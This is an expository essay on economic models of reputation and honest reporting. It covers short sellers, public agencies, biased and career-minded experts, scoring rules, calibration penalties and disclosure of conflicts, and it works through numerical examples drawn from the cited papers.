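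Andrew Left's trial shows how the honest-error defence works in court. Left founded Citron Research and published reports on companies for more than two decades, often as a short seller, someone who profits when a share falls. Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question* quotes him as saying on the witness stand, "Everything I wrote was what I believed to be true." The American Bazaar's *Federal jury finds Citron Research founder Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury convicted him in June 2026. Other short sellers had already changed their small print after his indictment in 2024. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* gives the example of Muddy Waters, which now warns readers that it may start closing "possibly all" of its position as soon as it publishes. Readers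 can't tell from a mistaken opinion alone whether its author believed it, but buying a share right after telling others to sell it is much harder to excuse as an honest error.

Benabou and Laroque's own remedy also concerns trading. They conclude that it may be necessary to restrict trading by insiders when truthfulness is hard to verify. The restriction reduces the gain from lying, so it works even if nobody detects the lie. In the example, a commentator who cannot trade gains nothing from a false call, so even a penalty close to zero deters it.

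A partial limit on the commentator's trading may not reduce its lying. If it could trade only half as many shares on every call, it would gain half as much from lying now, but its reputation would also be worth half as much later, so it would lie exactly as often as before. A cap helps if the commentator has another reason to value its following, such as subscription fees, because the cap then reduces the gain from lying and leaves most of the reputational penalty in place. Even a complete ban removes only the trading motive, since experts with no stake in the decision can still misreport to look skilled.

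Gelsomini compares some milder rules. Making traders disclose each trade afterwards doesn't stop manipulation, because a trader can buy, let the disclosure push the price up, and then sell. In the model, the US short-swing rule does stop this by making a company's officers and directors give up profits from any trade they reverse within six months. But it also discourages honest reversals that would have brought the price closer to the share's real value, and it doesn't cover a commentator from outside the company.

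## A patient institution that reports every period

A health agency or a central bank expects to keep reporting for decades, and people can usually check its reports afterwards, so it should meet the basic condition for truthful reporting more easily than a market commentator. But a long future also gives it time to build a reputation for less than full honesty, which usually benefits it more. After becoming chairman of the US Federal Reserve in 1987, Alan Greenspan told a congressional subcommittee that central banking had taught him to "mumble with great incoherence". Mathevet and colleagues quote the remark in their study of how an institution can become known for softening what it reveals.

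### The payoff from a binding rule

In the earlier health agency example, the risk is high in 30% of periods, and the agency earns 1 whenever people take precautions. The agency's commitment payoff is the most it could earn if it could bind itself in advance to a public rule for issuing warnings.

The agency earns 0.3 per period by always telling the truth, as before. It earns more by committing to warn in every high-risk period and in a share p of low-risk ones. People heed a warning as long as it is at least as likely to be true as false, so p can be at most 3/7, as in the first calculation. At that rate the agency warns in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all periods, and people take precautions each time. For any probability of high risk m below one half, the commitment payoff is 2m, twice the payoff from telling the truth. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow made this calculation famous in 2011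 with an example about a prosecutor.

The public gains nothing from this rule. People are right after every "low" report and after half of the warnings, or 70% of the time overall, and they would do equally well by ignoring the agency. If the agency lied in only 40% of low-risk periods, it would earn 0.58 and people would be right 72% of the time, so they would do better by listening.

### When people know the agency is strategic

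No law binds an agency to mislead the public in exactly three of every seven low-risk periods. Repeated interaction might enforce that rate instead, with people threatening to stop listening if the agency lies more often, but they cannot observe the lying rate. After each period they learn what the risk was and what the agency reported, but they cannot tell whether a false warning is one of the permitted three in seven or an extra one.

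For the agency to lie only some of the time, its loss from being punished for a false warning must exactly equal its gain from the lie. With no punishment it would always warn, and with severe punishment it would never lie. Because the loss and gain are equal, the agency is no better off in low-risk periods than if it told the truth, so on average it earns what a truthful agency earns, 0.3. More patience does not help, because the punishment always has to match the gain. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin described this kind of loss in 1990, and Mathevet and colleagues show that full truth is the best equilibrium a patient agency can have in this game.

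The same loss arises whenever the ideal rule involves chance, and *Persuasion for the long run* offers two ways around it. One is a random device that the agency sees before it reports and the public sees afterwards. Here the device could be a wheel with seven equal sectors, three of them marked "warn". If the agency gives a false warning when the wheel has stopped on another sector, the public can tell that it cheated. The threat of permanent distrust therefore deters such warnings, and the agency can earn 0.6. But somebody has to publish the wheel's results honestly, and Pei (2020) objects in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* that doing so is against the agency's interest.

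The other way is a "review aggregator", an outside body that publishes the average accuracy of the agency's reports after long delays. The agency can then tell a limited number of lies without being penalized for each one, but a total well above that limit will show in the average. The public must not know when the next review is due, probably because people could otherwise guess how many lies the agency had left.

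### Imitating a type that people think possible

The limit of 0.3 no longer holds if people think it possible, though unlikely, that the agency follows a fixed rule whatever the temptation. In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, Fudenberg and Levine (1992) proved that a very patient player then earns, in every equilibrium, at least close to what it would earn by committing to that rule. If people think a wide enough range of rules possible, the player earns close to the most it could by committing to any rule.

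The reason is easiest to see when the fixed rule is always to tell the truth. Suppose people think there is a 1% chance that the agency follows this rule. Suppose also that a strategic agency would warn whenever the risk is high. People ignore warnings only if they expect false ones in more than 3/7 of low-risk periods, and so expect "low" reports in fewer than 4/7 of them. A truthful agency always reports "low" in these periods, so by Bayes' rule, each "low" report when people would ignore warnings multiplies their belief that the agency is truthful by more than 7/4. Eight such reports raise it from 1% to at least 88%. Once this belief exceeds 4/7, people heed warnings even if they are sure that a strategic agency would always lie.

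So an agency that tells the truth has at most eight low-risk periods in which people would have ignored a warning. Even if these all come at the start, it earns about 0.27 per period on average at d = 0.99 and nearly 0.3 at d = 0.999. A 1% doubt therefore rules out permanent babbling if the agency is patient enough, whereas the basic condition could not rule it out.

The argument also works for a rule that includes lies, though chance then makes the record noisier and people need more reports to recognise the rule. If an agency imitates a type that lies in 40% of low-risk periods, people will come to expect roughly that much lying. They then heed its warnings, and it earns about 0.58.

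The theorem gives the agency's payoff but little information about its behaviour. The agency cannot simply copy the type in equilibrium, because of the same circularity that kept Benabou and Laroque's commentator from being fully honest.

### How the agency manages its reputation

Mathevet and colleagues used computation and proofs to study the equilibrium that is best for the agency. People in their model think the agency may be a type that lies at a fixed rate below 3/7. The strategic agency always warns when the risk is high. When the risk is low, it lies more often than the type it is imitating, so each lie lowers its reputation (the probability people assign to its being the fixed-rate type) and each truthful "low" report raises it.

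When its reputation is low, the agency lies as often as people will tolerate. If its reputation is close to zero, it lies in 3/7 of low-risk periods. The rate rises with reputation because people expect fewer lies from the fixed-rate type. If that type lies 20% of the time and people think there is a 25% chance that the agency is that type, the agency can lie in about half of low-risk periods. At such a low reputation, the agency has too little to lose for the loss to deter further lying, so a false warning must also bring a punishment, such as people ignoring its warnings for a while, which hurts both sides. If the agency is impatient, people may also have to disregard some warnings at random, including true ones.

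In the middle range, the agency still lies some of the time, but the change in its reputation is enough to limit its lying. Its future is worth more after telling the truth than after lying, and the difference exactly equals what it gains from the lie. People heed every warning, and nobody has to carry out a wasteful punishment.

When its reputation is very high, the agency warns in every period, whatever the risk. People still obey because they are nearly certain that they are dealing with the more honest type. The agency would gain less from the reputation earned by one more truthful report than it would lose from people not taking precautions, so it exploits its reputation, as Sobel's enemy did. At d = 0.98, it does so only when its reputation is good enough to bring precautions in about 98% of periods, with later periods weighted less. Mathevet and colleagues mention Toyota's safety recalls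 and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as possible cases of firms that relaxed their standards when they were most popular, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

The low and high ranges shrink to nothing as the agency becomes more patient. In the limit it lies in about 3/7 of low-risk periods at almost any reputation, even if the type it imitates lies much less, and people heed its warnings. (The proof assumes that lying increases with reputation, which the computations nearly always confirmed for patient agencies.) With m = 0.3, their formula gives these payoffs:

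| How often the fixed-rate type lies when the risk is low | Payoff from copying it exactly, once people trust the agency | Best payoff for a very patient agency |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.59 |

An agency can't hide its lies by imitating a type that never lies, because the first lie exposes it. Imitating a type that occasionally lies is much more useful, since any single false warning might have come from that type.

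At a given level of patience, an agency can do worse by imitating a type closer to the ideal rate of 3/7, or about 43%, even though the table suggests imitating the closest type possible. In the computations with d at 0.9 and 0.95, an agency did better imitating a type that lied 20% of the time than one that lied 30% of the time, at every reputation up to 0.85. The 30% type became the better choice only when d was close to 1.

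People can hardly tell a near-ideal type from a strategic agency, so one report barely moves the agency's reputation. At d = 0.95, the agency will lie unless telling the truth leads to a future worth at least 0.053 more per period than lying does. Its best payoff ranges from 0.3 with no reputation to 1 with a perfect one, which leaves room for about 13 steps of that size. A reputation can climb from 10% to 90% in two steps if the type lies 20% of the time, but the same climb takes at least 60 steps if the type lies 42% of the time. Most of those steps must then be worth too little to discourage a lie, so people have to fall back on spells of distrust, and the agency earns little more than the 0.3 it would earn if they knew it was strategic.

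### How long the reputation lasts

The strategic agency lies more often than the type it imitates, so people eventually learn its true type from its record. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove more generally that if others see a player's conduct only imperfectly, the player cannot permanently keep a reputation for conduct it would not choose if everyone knew its type. The result covers the health agency because people see each report and each outcome but not the agency's probability of lying.

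People's opinion of the agency cannot settle while they are still unsure about it. If it did, one more report would hardly change their minds, so a lie would barely hurt the agency's reputation, and the agency would lie more than the type does. Over many reports, people would notice the difference and their opinion would move again.

Cripps and colleagues explain that this result is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's theorem that a patient player earns nearly its commitment payoff. Fudenberg and Levine fix people's initial doubt and then consider more and more patient players, for whom the good years make up nearly all of the payoff. Cripps and colleagues also fix the player's patience and examine what has happened after enough periods.

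The eventual loss therefore matters more the sooner it comes. Suppose the agency lies in 3/7 of low-risk periods and people start with even odds that it is the fixed-rate type. If that type lies 40% of the time, the belief typically takes about 2,500 periods to fall to 5%, or 48 years of weekly reports. If that type lies 20% of the time, the belief takes about 31 periods, or seven months. At d = 0.99, the periods after the 2,500th have almost no weight in the agency's total payoff, while those after the 31st have 73% of the weight. A patient agency can still use a 5% reputation, so its payoff falls more slowly than the belief. But the faster loss explains why the best payoff in the table is only 0.51 with the 20% type.

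Once people know that the agency is strategic, it can earn no more than 0.3 per period. It might then babble, or it might always tell the truth because people would stop believing it after a lie. Full truth would serve the public much better than an agency that lies three times in seven. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need some source of fresh uncertainty. At a central bank, this might come from a new governor whose character the public doesn't yet know.

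### Sources that dislike lying

*Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) does not rely on the odd belief that an agency might mechanically lie at a fixed rate. Every source in its basic model is strategic, and everybody knows that any source would mislead people who took it at its word. Sources differ only in how much they dislike lying. This private lying cost, c, is below 1, the gain from being believed. With m = 0.3, the commitment payoff is 0.3 + 0.3(1 − c), which is 0.6 when c = 0 and 0.45 when c = 0.5. If people knew c, no source could earn more than 0.3, because occasional lying would again require a punishment equal to the gain.

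If they do not know it, an unscrupulous source can pass for a scrupulous one. The formula in Pei's earlier draft gives the most that a very patient source can earn:

| Highest lying cost that people think possible | Source with no lying cost | Source with the highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| just below 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The probability that a source is the most scrupulous type doesn't matter, because a patient source is willing to take the time to build a reputation for being that type. The most scrupulous type has nobody more trustworthy to imitate, so it earns only what it would by telling the truth. In Pei's equilibria, unscrupulous sources run their reputations down and then rebuild them. They can do this because the scrupulous type sometimes lies too.

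Pei finds that an unscrupulous source can earn less if people also think it might be ethical. An ethical source has a lying cost above 1, so it prefers the truth even when people would believe a lie. The unscrupulous source needs ethical sources to lie sometimes too, so that a lie doesn't give it away. A source with a cost only slightly above 1 may be willing to lie sometimes. But if people also think that some sources would never lie, the mildly ethical source can copy those and earn 0.3 without lying. It then has little reason to lie, and the unscrupulous source can no longer lie without giving itself away. The problem goes away if sources can declare at the outset whether they are ethical, because those that say they are then report truthfully and the rest carry on as before.

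These payoffs are the highest a source can get, whereas Fudenberg and Levine's theorem guarantees a minimum payoff in every equilibrium. Pei calls the main result a proof of concept because it covers only a special class of games.

### A record of kept promises

The public in these models remembers every report and outcome. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) assume a much simpler record. A firm announces what it is about to do, and later customers see only whether it kept its word each time. An honest firm chooses its announcements strategically but always does what it announced, while the other type of firm can break its word.

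In their example, supplying high quality earns a trusted firm 1 when costs are low and loses it 1 when costs are high, and customers cannot see the costs. If costs are low 70% of the time, a firm with a reputation for always supplying high quality earns an average of 0.4. A firm with a reputation for honesty can promise high quality when costs are low and admit to low quality when they are high, which earns it an average of 0.7. The reputation for honesty is more valuable because it lets the firm adjust its quality to its costs.

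Even a patient firm may earn nothing if customers suspect that only a dishonest firm would promise high quality. Honest firms then avoid making the promise, so the suspicion persists and no firm earns anything. A small chance that the firm has no choice about quality prevents this. For instance, a contractor may be too ill to do good work, or an inspection may force a factory to supply high quality. An honest firm must then sometimes promise high quality, so the promise can't be strong evidence of dishonesty, and the firm's reputation rises each time it keeps its word to customers who doubted it. If each kind of constraint arises 1% of the time, a patient firm, honest or dishonest, earns at least 0.67 in every equilibrium.

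### When people doubt the rule itself

An institution may announce a rule, follow it, and still lose its audience. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko, 2025) studies a seller who really is bound to a test that passes every good product and 3/7 of bad ones. Since 30% of products are good, half of those that pass are good. Buyers trust the test at first but keep comparing it with the possibility that it is worthless and passes 60% of products at random.

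Under the worthless test, only 30% of the products that pass would be good. Each good purchase therefore makes the worthless test 0.6 times as plausible relative to the announced rule, and each bad one makes it 1.4 times as plausible. When this relative plausibility passes a threshold, buyers stop trusting the test and stop buying. They then see no more evidence about quality, so they never come back.

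With a threshold just below 1.4, buyers stop trusting the test if their first purchase is bad, which happens half the time. Others lose trust later. In Ko's simulations, only about 32% of sequences of buyers still trusted the test in the long run, which leaves the seller about 0.19 per period. A fully truthful test earns 0.3 and never arouses suspicion, since every product that passes it is good. Reputation therefore favours complete honesty, but only if buyers lose trust quickly. With a threshold above roughly 1.65, a patient seller earns more from the dishonest test than from the truthful one. For more suspicious buyers, a test that passes fewer bad products may earn more than either.

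The result also depends on what people learn after they do as the source wishes. In another of Ko's examples, a traffic authority puts up signs warning of speed checks, including on some days when there are none. Drivers who slow down never find out whether the police were there, and those who speed on days without a sign never encounter a check. Neither group sees evidence against the authority, so it can keep lying at the ideal rate indefinitely. A health agency may be in the same position if people who follow its warnings can't tell afterwards whether the danger was real.

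## Experts who misreport to look unbiased or skilled

In the models so far, a source wants its audience to believe something false, and concern for its reputation sometimes deters it from misreporting. An expert with no wish to mislead anyone may also misreport, because the truth would make them look biased or incompetent. In that case, a stronger concern for reputation makes the expert less truthful.

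### Avoiding what a biased adviser would say

During the Cold War, a US foreign policy analyst who recommended better relations with Cuba risked looking soft on communism. Morris gives this as an example of what he calls political correctness, in which an expert who shares the receiver's aims hides a conclusion because a biased expert would have reached it too.

Suppose engaging with Cuba is equally likely to turn out right or wrong. The analyst has evidence that points the right way 75% of the time, and reports "engage" or "isolate". The government then picks a policy between 0 (full isolation) and 1 (full engagement), and everyone later learns whether engagement was right. The government's loss is the squared distance between its policy and the right one, multiplied by the importance of the decision. A well-meaning analyst wants to minimise the same loss. A biased one wants as much engagement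 as possible, whatever the evidence. At the start, the government thinks the analyst is equally likely to be either kind.

The analyst advises on two such decisions. In the second, the analyst no longer has a reputation to protect, so a well-meaning analyst reports the evidence and a biased one says "engage". After hearing "engage", the government picks a probability that engagement is right: 0.75 if it is certain that the analyst is well-meaning, 0.58 if it thinks the chances are even, and 0.50 if it is certain that the analyst is biased. A well-meaning analyst therefore also wants a good reputation, because a government that distrusts its adviser gives good advice too little weight.

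Now take the first decision, and suppose that a well-meaning analyst reports the evidence there as well. A biased analyst who cares equally about both decisions does best by saying "engage" every time. Bayes' rule then gives the analyst's reputation after each report:

| Report | Outcome | Belief that the analyst is well-meaning (0.50 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| "isolate" | right or wrong | 1.00 |
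| "engage" | right | 0.43 |
| "engage" | wrong | 0.20 |

Recommending engagement damages the analyst's reputation even when it proves right. If engagement is the right policy, a well-meaning analyst recommends it 75% of the time and a biased one always does, so even a correct "engage" makes the analyst seem more likely to be biased. The damage occurs even if biased analysts do not always lie. They must still say "engage" more often than well-meaning ones do, because otherwise the report would not harm their reputation and they would have no reason to say anything else.

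A well-meaning analyst whose evidence favours engagement thinks the best policy is 0.75. The government will pick 0.58 after "engage" and 0.25 after "isolate", so saying "engage" reduces the expected loss on the first decision by 0.22. Saying "isolate" instead gives the analyst a perfect reputation, which reduces the expected loss on the second decision by 0.019. The analyst therefore tells the truth if the second decision matters at most 12 times as much as the first.

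Once some well-meaning analysts hold back evidence for engagement, the others have more reason to do so. If the government expects them to report such evidence only 80% of the time, it gives an "engage" report less weight. Telling the truth then gains only 0.14 on the first decision, and the report does slightly more harm to the analyst's reputation. An analyst would now be truthful only if the second decision mattered at most seven times as much as the first.

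Morris proves that if the future matters enough, analysts' reports convey no information in the first decision. Suppose they conveyed some. Well-meaning analysts would then sometimes say "engage", which they would do only if it barely hurt their reputation. That requires biased analysts to say it hardly more often than well-meaning ones. But then the government would believe the report, and biased analysts could send it with almost no damage to their reputation. They would therefore send it every time, and saying "engage" would damage the sender's reputation, which is a contradiction. That leaves only babbling, in which the government ignores both "isolate" and "engage". The breakdown is certain only when the present decision is minor compared with the later ones, so it tends to happen where it does least harm.

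### When a concern for reputation still helps

Morris separates three effects on the receiver. One is the discipline effect, in which biased advisers lie less in order to look unbiased. In the example, a biased analyst who cares ten times as much about the second decision as about the first lies in only 29% of the cases where the evidence favours isolation. This makes an "engage" report less suspicious, so well-meaning analysts have less reason to misreport, and they stay truthful until the second decision matters about 48 times as much as the first.

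The sorting effect is that the receiver learns whom to trust. When a biased analyst always says "engage", this learning reduces the government's expected loss on the second decision from 0.229 to 0.225. The political correctness effect is the loss of honest advice from well-meaning experts. If honest advice broke down completely, the expected loss on the first decision would rise from 0.229 to 0.250, the same as with no adviser. Any of the three effects can dominate, depending on the stakes.

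The result also depends on everyone knowing which way a biased adviser leans. In Sobel's friend-or-enemy game, the enemy wants whichever action is wrong, so neither report looks suspicious and a friend loses nothing by telling the truth. If equal numbers of analysts favoured engagement and isolation, both reports would be equally suspect, and a well-meaning analyst could be truthful. With more than two possible reports, advisers would shift their reports towards the middle. If the evidence were always right, fear of exposure could keep both biased and well-meaning analysts truthful, as it did the perfectly informed market commentator.

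*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a case in which concern for reputation destroys all the benefit of dealing with an expert. A mechanic decides whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine. Motorists see which repairs the mechanic has done but not which ones the cars needed, and they know that a dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine. If one more replacement would drive customers away, an honest mechanic will do a tune-up even on a car that needs a new engine. Motorists who understand this already stay away. A mechanic with a slightly better reputation is then one replacement away from losing customers, and the same reasoning applies at each higher level of reputation. The paper shows that these losses can be avoided if customers also take a long view, as a taxi firm might. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) finds that the result requires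 that customers can stay away and that every action that would attract them might look like the work of a bad expert.

### Agreeing with the consensus to look skilled

Most forecasters worry more about seeming unskilled than about seeming biased. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who has no stake in how people use the advice and cares only about being seen as well informed.

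Suppose a forecaster tells a client each year whether research points to a recession. Good forecasters' research is right 80% of the time and poor forecasters' research 50% of the time. The two kinds are equally common, and forecasters don't know which kind they are, so each expects to be right 65% of the time. The client assumes forecasters report truthfully, and learns afterwards whether there was a recession. By Bayes' rule, a correct report raises the client's probability that the forecaster is good from 0.50 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29.

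In a typical year, everyone thinks there is a 90% chance of no recession. If a forecaster's research points to one, the chance that it is right is

(0.1 × 0.65) / (0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.35) = 0.17.

A truthful report will therefore probably look like a mistake. It gives the forecaster an expected reputation of 0.17 × 0.62 + 0.83 × 0.29 = 0.34, compared with 0.56 for reporting "no recession". The table shows how the choice changes with the consensus.

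| Consensus against the forecaster's finding | Chance that the finding is right | Expected reputation after the truth | Expected reputation after a misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 55% | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 32% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 17% | 0.34 | 0.56 |

Reporting truthfully is a forecaster's best response to a trusting client only when the prior probability of a recession is between 0.35 and 0.65. Outside that range, the consensus is stronger evidence than the forecaster's research, so a forecaster who wants to be right has to ignore the research. These limits follow from forecasters' average accuracy of 65%. If they were right 80% of the time on average, truthful reporting would be the best response for any prior between 0.2 and 0.8.

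Clients who understand this learn nothing from the reports. If every forecaster says "no recession" whatever the research shows, all reputations stay at 0.50. When the consensus puts the probability of no recession at 90%, forecasters can't be truthful even some of the time, because a "recession" report would still lead to an expected reputation of 0.34, while keeping quiet would lead to at least 0.50. Clients therefore miss a useful warning that would have raised their estimate of the probability of a recession from 10% to 17%.

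Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when research can produce many different findings, experts can be completely honest only in specially balanced cases. An analyst whose work points to 8% growth when everyone expects 2% fears that the client will blame the figure on poor research, and so reports a figure closer to 2%. Because the client allows for this, exact figures lose their meaning and the client learns only broad categories such as "high" and "low". Competition does not change this, provided that the forecasters' errors are independent. Forecasters who know their own ability do somewhat better, because an able one has more confidence in a surprising finding. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, such forecasters always convey some information.

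A related distortion arises when only one kind of advice leads to a visible result. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert, such as a senior doctor, who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The safe option reveals nothing about the expert's skill, so it leaves their reputation unchanged. If the expert gains 1 from a visible success and loses 3 from a visible failure, they recommend the risky option only when its chance of success is at least 3/(1 + 3), or 75%. If a more eminent expert also gains 1 from a success but loses 9 from a failure, the threshold is 90%. The model assumes that failures hurt eminent experts this much more, and the paper gives counterexamples in which the pattern reverses.

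### Forecasters and evaluators in the laboratory

It is hard to tell whether real forecasters misread their private findings on purpose, because those findings are rarely visible to others. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, recreated the situation in a laboratory with 94 subjects, using balls with a coloured shell around a coloured core. A reporter sees a ball's shell and wants an evaluator to think that the shell was a good guide to the core. The ball is equally likely to come from either of two urns. In the informative urn, the shell always matches the core. In the other, the shell is equally likely to be blue or orange, whatever the core's colour.

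Before seeing the shell, the reporter chooses either to report its colour truthfully or always to report blue, the more common core colour. The evaluator sees the report and the core, then estimates the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter's pay rises with this estimate, and the evaluator's pay depends on how accurate the estimate is. In some rounds 60% of the cores were blue and in others 80%. In theory, truthful reporting can be an equilibrium when up to 75% of cores are blue. The experiment ran for 64 rounds, and the results below come from the later rounds, when subjects had experienced each setting.

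| | 60% blue cores | 80% blue cores |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters who chose the truthful plan | 49% | 37% |
| Evaluators' average estimate after "blue" proved right | 54% | 56% |
| Correct estimate, given what reporters actually did | 57% | 55% |
| Evaluators' average estimate after "blue" proved wrong | 35% | 30% |
| Correct estimate, given what reporters actually did | 40% | 44% |

Reporters misreported more often when the outcome was more predictable, as the theory implies, but about half misreported even when truth-telling could have been an equilibrium. Subjects in the cheap-talk experiments that Woon describes revealed more than theory predicts, so wanting to look well informed seems to counteract that tendency. Reporters also differed widely. About 41% misreported most of the time in both settings, 30% told the truth in both, and only 15% switched between truth and misreporting as the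 theory predicts.

Evaluators misjudged when to trust reporters. With 80% blue cores, a wrong "blue" report was often a deliberate misreport and so was weak evidence about the urn, but evaluators punished it heavily. Their estimates fit a belief that reporters were more truthful in that setting, when they were less truthful. Meloso and colleagues show that evaluators would behave this way if they assumed that all accurate reports were truthful and all inaccurate ones were misreports. The overreaction reduced the gain from misreporting, but with 80% blue cores, always saying "blue" still earned reporters an estimate about ten percentage points higher.

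Replacing the evaluators with a computer that treated every report as truthful raised the share of truthful plans from 49% to about 66% in the 60% setting, but made no significant difference in the 80% setting. A computer that began with uncertain beliefs and updated them with experience made no difference in either setting. The audience's trust is therefore part of what encourages honesty, but only when the outcome is uncertain enough.

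Meloso and colleagues suggest making forecasters' accuracy more prominent to clients. In the recession example, this would work if the chances were close to even. With a 90% consensus it would do harm, because a forecaster who wants to be right will repeat the consensus.

### Paying for stated probabilities

A better reward depends on the probability that the forecaster states. A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which forecasters expect to earn most by stating the probability they actually believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one, the quadratic rule, in 1950. The forecaster states a probability r, and receives a top fee times

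1 − (r − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes p but states r loses (r − p)² of the top fee on average, so the best choice is r = p. The rule doesn't require the client to have any opinion about the forecaster's character, and so it avoids the circularity that defeats reputation. Meloso and colleagues paid their evaluators with a version of it, in which the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize. That version also works for people who dislike risk.

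The difficulty is that the fee must be large. With a 90% consensus against a recession, a truthful forecaster would state a 17% chance of one after research that points to a recession and 5.6% after research that doesn't. Stating 5.6% instead of 17% costs the forecaster only 0.013 of the top fee but raises their expected reputation by 0.22. So the top fee must be worth at least 16.5 times as much to the forecaster as a rise in reputation from certainly poor to certainly good. If that rise is worth $10,000, the top fee has to be about $165,000 a forecast. With an 80% consensus, about $31,000 would be enough.

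The client would pay nearly all of this money for no information. A forecaster who does no research and always states 10% earns 0.910 of the top fee on average, compared with 0.913 for one who does the research and reports it truthfully. The client could subtract a fixed 0.91 of the top fee from every payment without changing the incentives, but a forecaster who had truthfully stated 17% would then owe the client almost $100,000 in a recession year.

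The same rule is much cheaper in Morris's example. The analyst's evidence moves the probability that engagement is right to either 75% or 25%, so a misreport costs a quarter of the top fee. If the second decision matters 20 times as much as the first, a top fee worth 0.6 times the first decision's importance is enough to keep a well-meaning analyst truthful. Proper scoring rules therefore work best for experts whose findings change the probabilities a lot.

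Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts stop working if the client pays only the best scorer. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that the chance of a recession is 17%. If all of them say so, each has one chance in ten of winning. If one says 16% instead, that forecaster wins alone whenever there is no recession, which all ten believe is 83% likely.

The success bonus that Lukyanov and Vlasova propose has a different weakness, because an organisation can set the right bonus only if it knows how much the expert values their reputation. In their example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, a bonus of 2 for each successful risky recommendation lowers the chance of success the expert requires before recommending the risky option from 75% to 50%. A bonus of 8 lowers it to 25%, so the expert starts to recommend options that will probably fail.

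### Penalising poor calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts state. For example, a recession should follow one in ten forecasts of 10%. Clients can check calibration from the forecaster's record alone. *Costly Miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) analyses a source that wants its audience to act in a certain way and bears a cost when its stated probabilities differ from the true ones. If the cost is high enough, the source can get the same payoff as if it could commit in advance to how it reports.

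That is less than full honesty, since the health agency earned its commitment payoff with warnings that were true only half the time. If the agency attaches "50% risk" to each warning, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but people take precautions twice as often as they need to. A calibration penalty stops the agency from lying about what its messages mean, but still lets it choose how much to reveal.

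The penalty does even less to make the recession forecaster truthful. A forecaster who states 5.6% every year to look skilled is badly calibrated, since recessions occur in 10% of years. But the forecaster can avoid the penalty by stating 10% every year, which is perfectly calibrated and tells the client nothing new. It also takes about 190 forecasts for the gap between 5.6% and 10% to exceed two standard errors, so detection is slow. Calibration is a useful check on exaggerated claims, but a forecaster who hides information can pass it.

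### A judge who favours extreme claims

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the audience can only update its opinion of one expert. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, show that an audience that must choose between two rivals can do better. One rival is an expert who knows the true value of a quantity between −1 and 1, and the other is a quack who knows nothing. Each states a number and wants to be picked by the audience, here a single judge. The judge has a rough estimate of the true value, which in the following example is never off by more than 0.25.

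If only one of the two numbers is within 0.25 of the judge's own estimate, the judge knows who the expert is. Often both are, and the judge then has no reason to prefer either. If the judge tosses a coin in these cases, the quack does best by stating a moderate number, because a guess of 0 is within 0.25 of the judge's estimate 25% of the time and a guess of 1 only 12.5% of the time. This creates the same pull towards the middle that spoils reports in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model.

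The judge can remove it by favouring the more extreme of two plausible claims. In equilibrium, a quack whose guess of 1 turns out to be plausible wins 92% of the time, compared with 46% for a plausible guess of 0. Every guess then wins about 11% of the time overall, so the quack has no reason to prefer moderate numbers. The expert tells the truth, because a false number would only reduce the expert's chances when both claims look plausible. The judge picks the expert 89% of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other way of organising the debate would do better. They apply the model mainly to people who train AI chatbots by choosing between two answers. The model implies that a chatbot with access to the facts will report them, and that invented answers come from the chatbot without access.

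This method is fragile, however, because a judge who finds two claims equally plausible does just as well by tossing a coin, and so has no incentive to use the odds that keep the expert honest. There is also still a babbling equilibrium, in which the claims convey no information. The method needs a rival and a judge who knows something about the subject, so it can't help a client who has only one recession forecaster. If the model is extended so that some values are more common than others, the expert stays truthful but the quack moves back towards moderate claims.

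### Publishing conflicts without names

Members of an expert panel may fear for their reputations and also have reasons to favour one side. For instance, some members of a committee assessing a new drug may have worked for its maker, and others for a competitor. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, ask how much the public should learn about such ties. In their model, each expert files a signed report for or against the drug and suffers a private loss if the report contradicts their own tie. When the truth about the drug later comes out, people revise their opinion of each expert's ability. An auditor who knows everyone's ties can publish nothing, each expert's tie by name, or only the number of ties to each side.

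Publishing the names of experts with ties gives those experts an excuse. If an expert with ties to the maker supports a drug that proves harmful, people attribute the report to the tie and conclude little about the expert's ability. If nobody knows about the tie, the mistake does its full damage to the expert's reputation. Publishing only the numbers lets people compare the reports with the ties and estimate how many experts went against their ties, but people have to spread the credit and blame across everyone who might have done so. The table gives the reputational benefit of following the evidence against a tie when few experts do so, relative to the benefit under secrecy.

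| What the auditor publishes | Panel of 3 | Panel of 10 | Panel of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each expert's tie, by name | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only the number of ties each way | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

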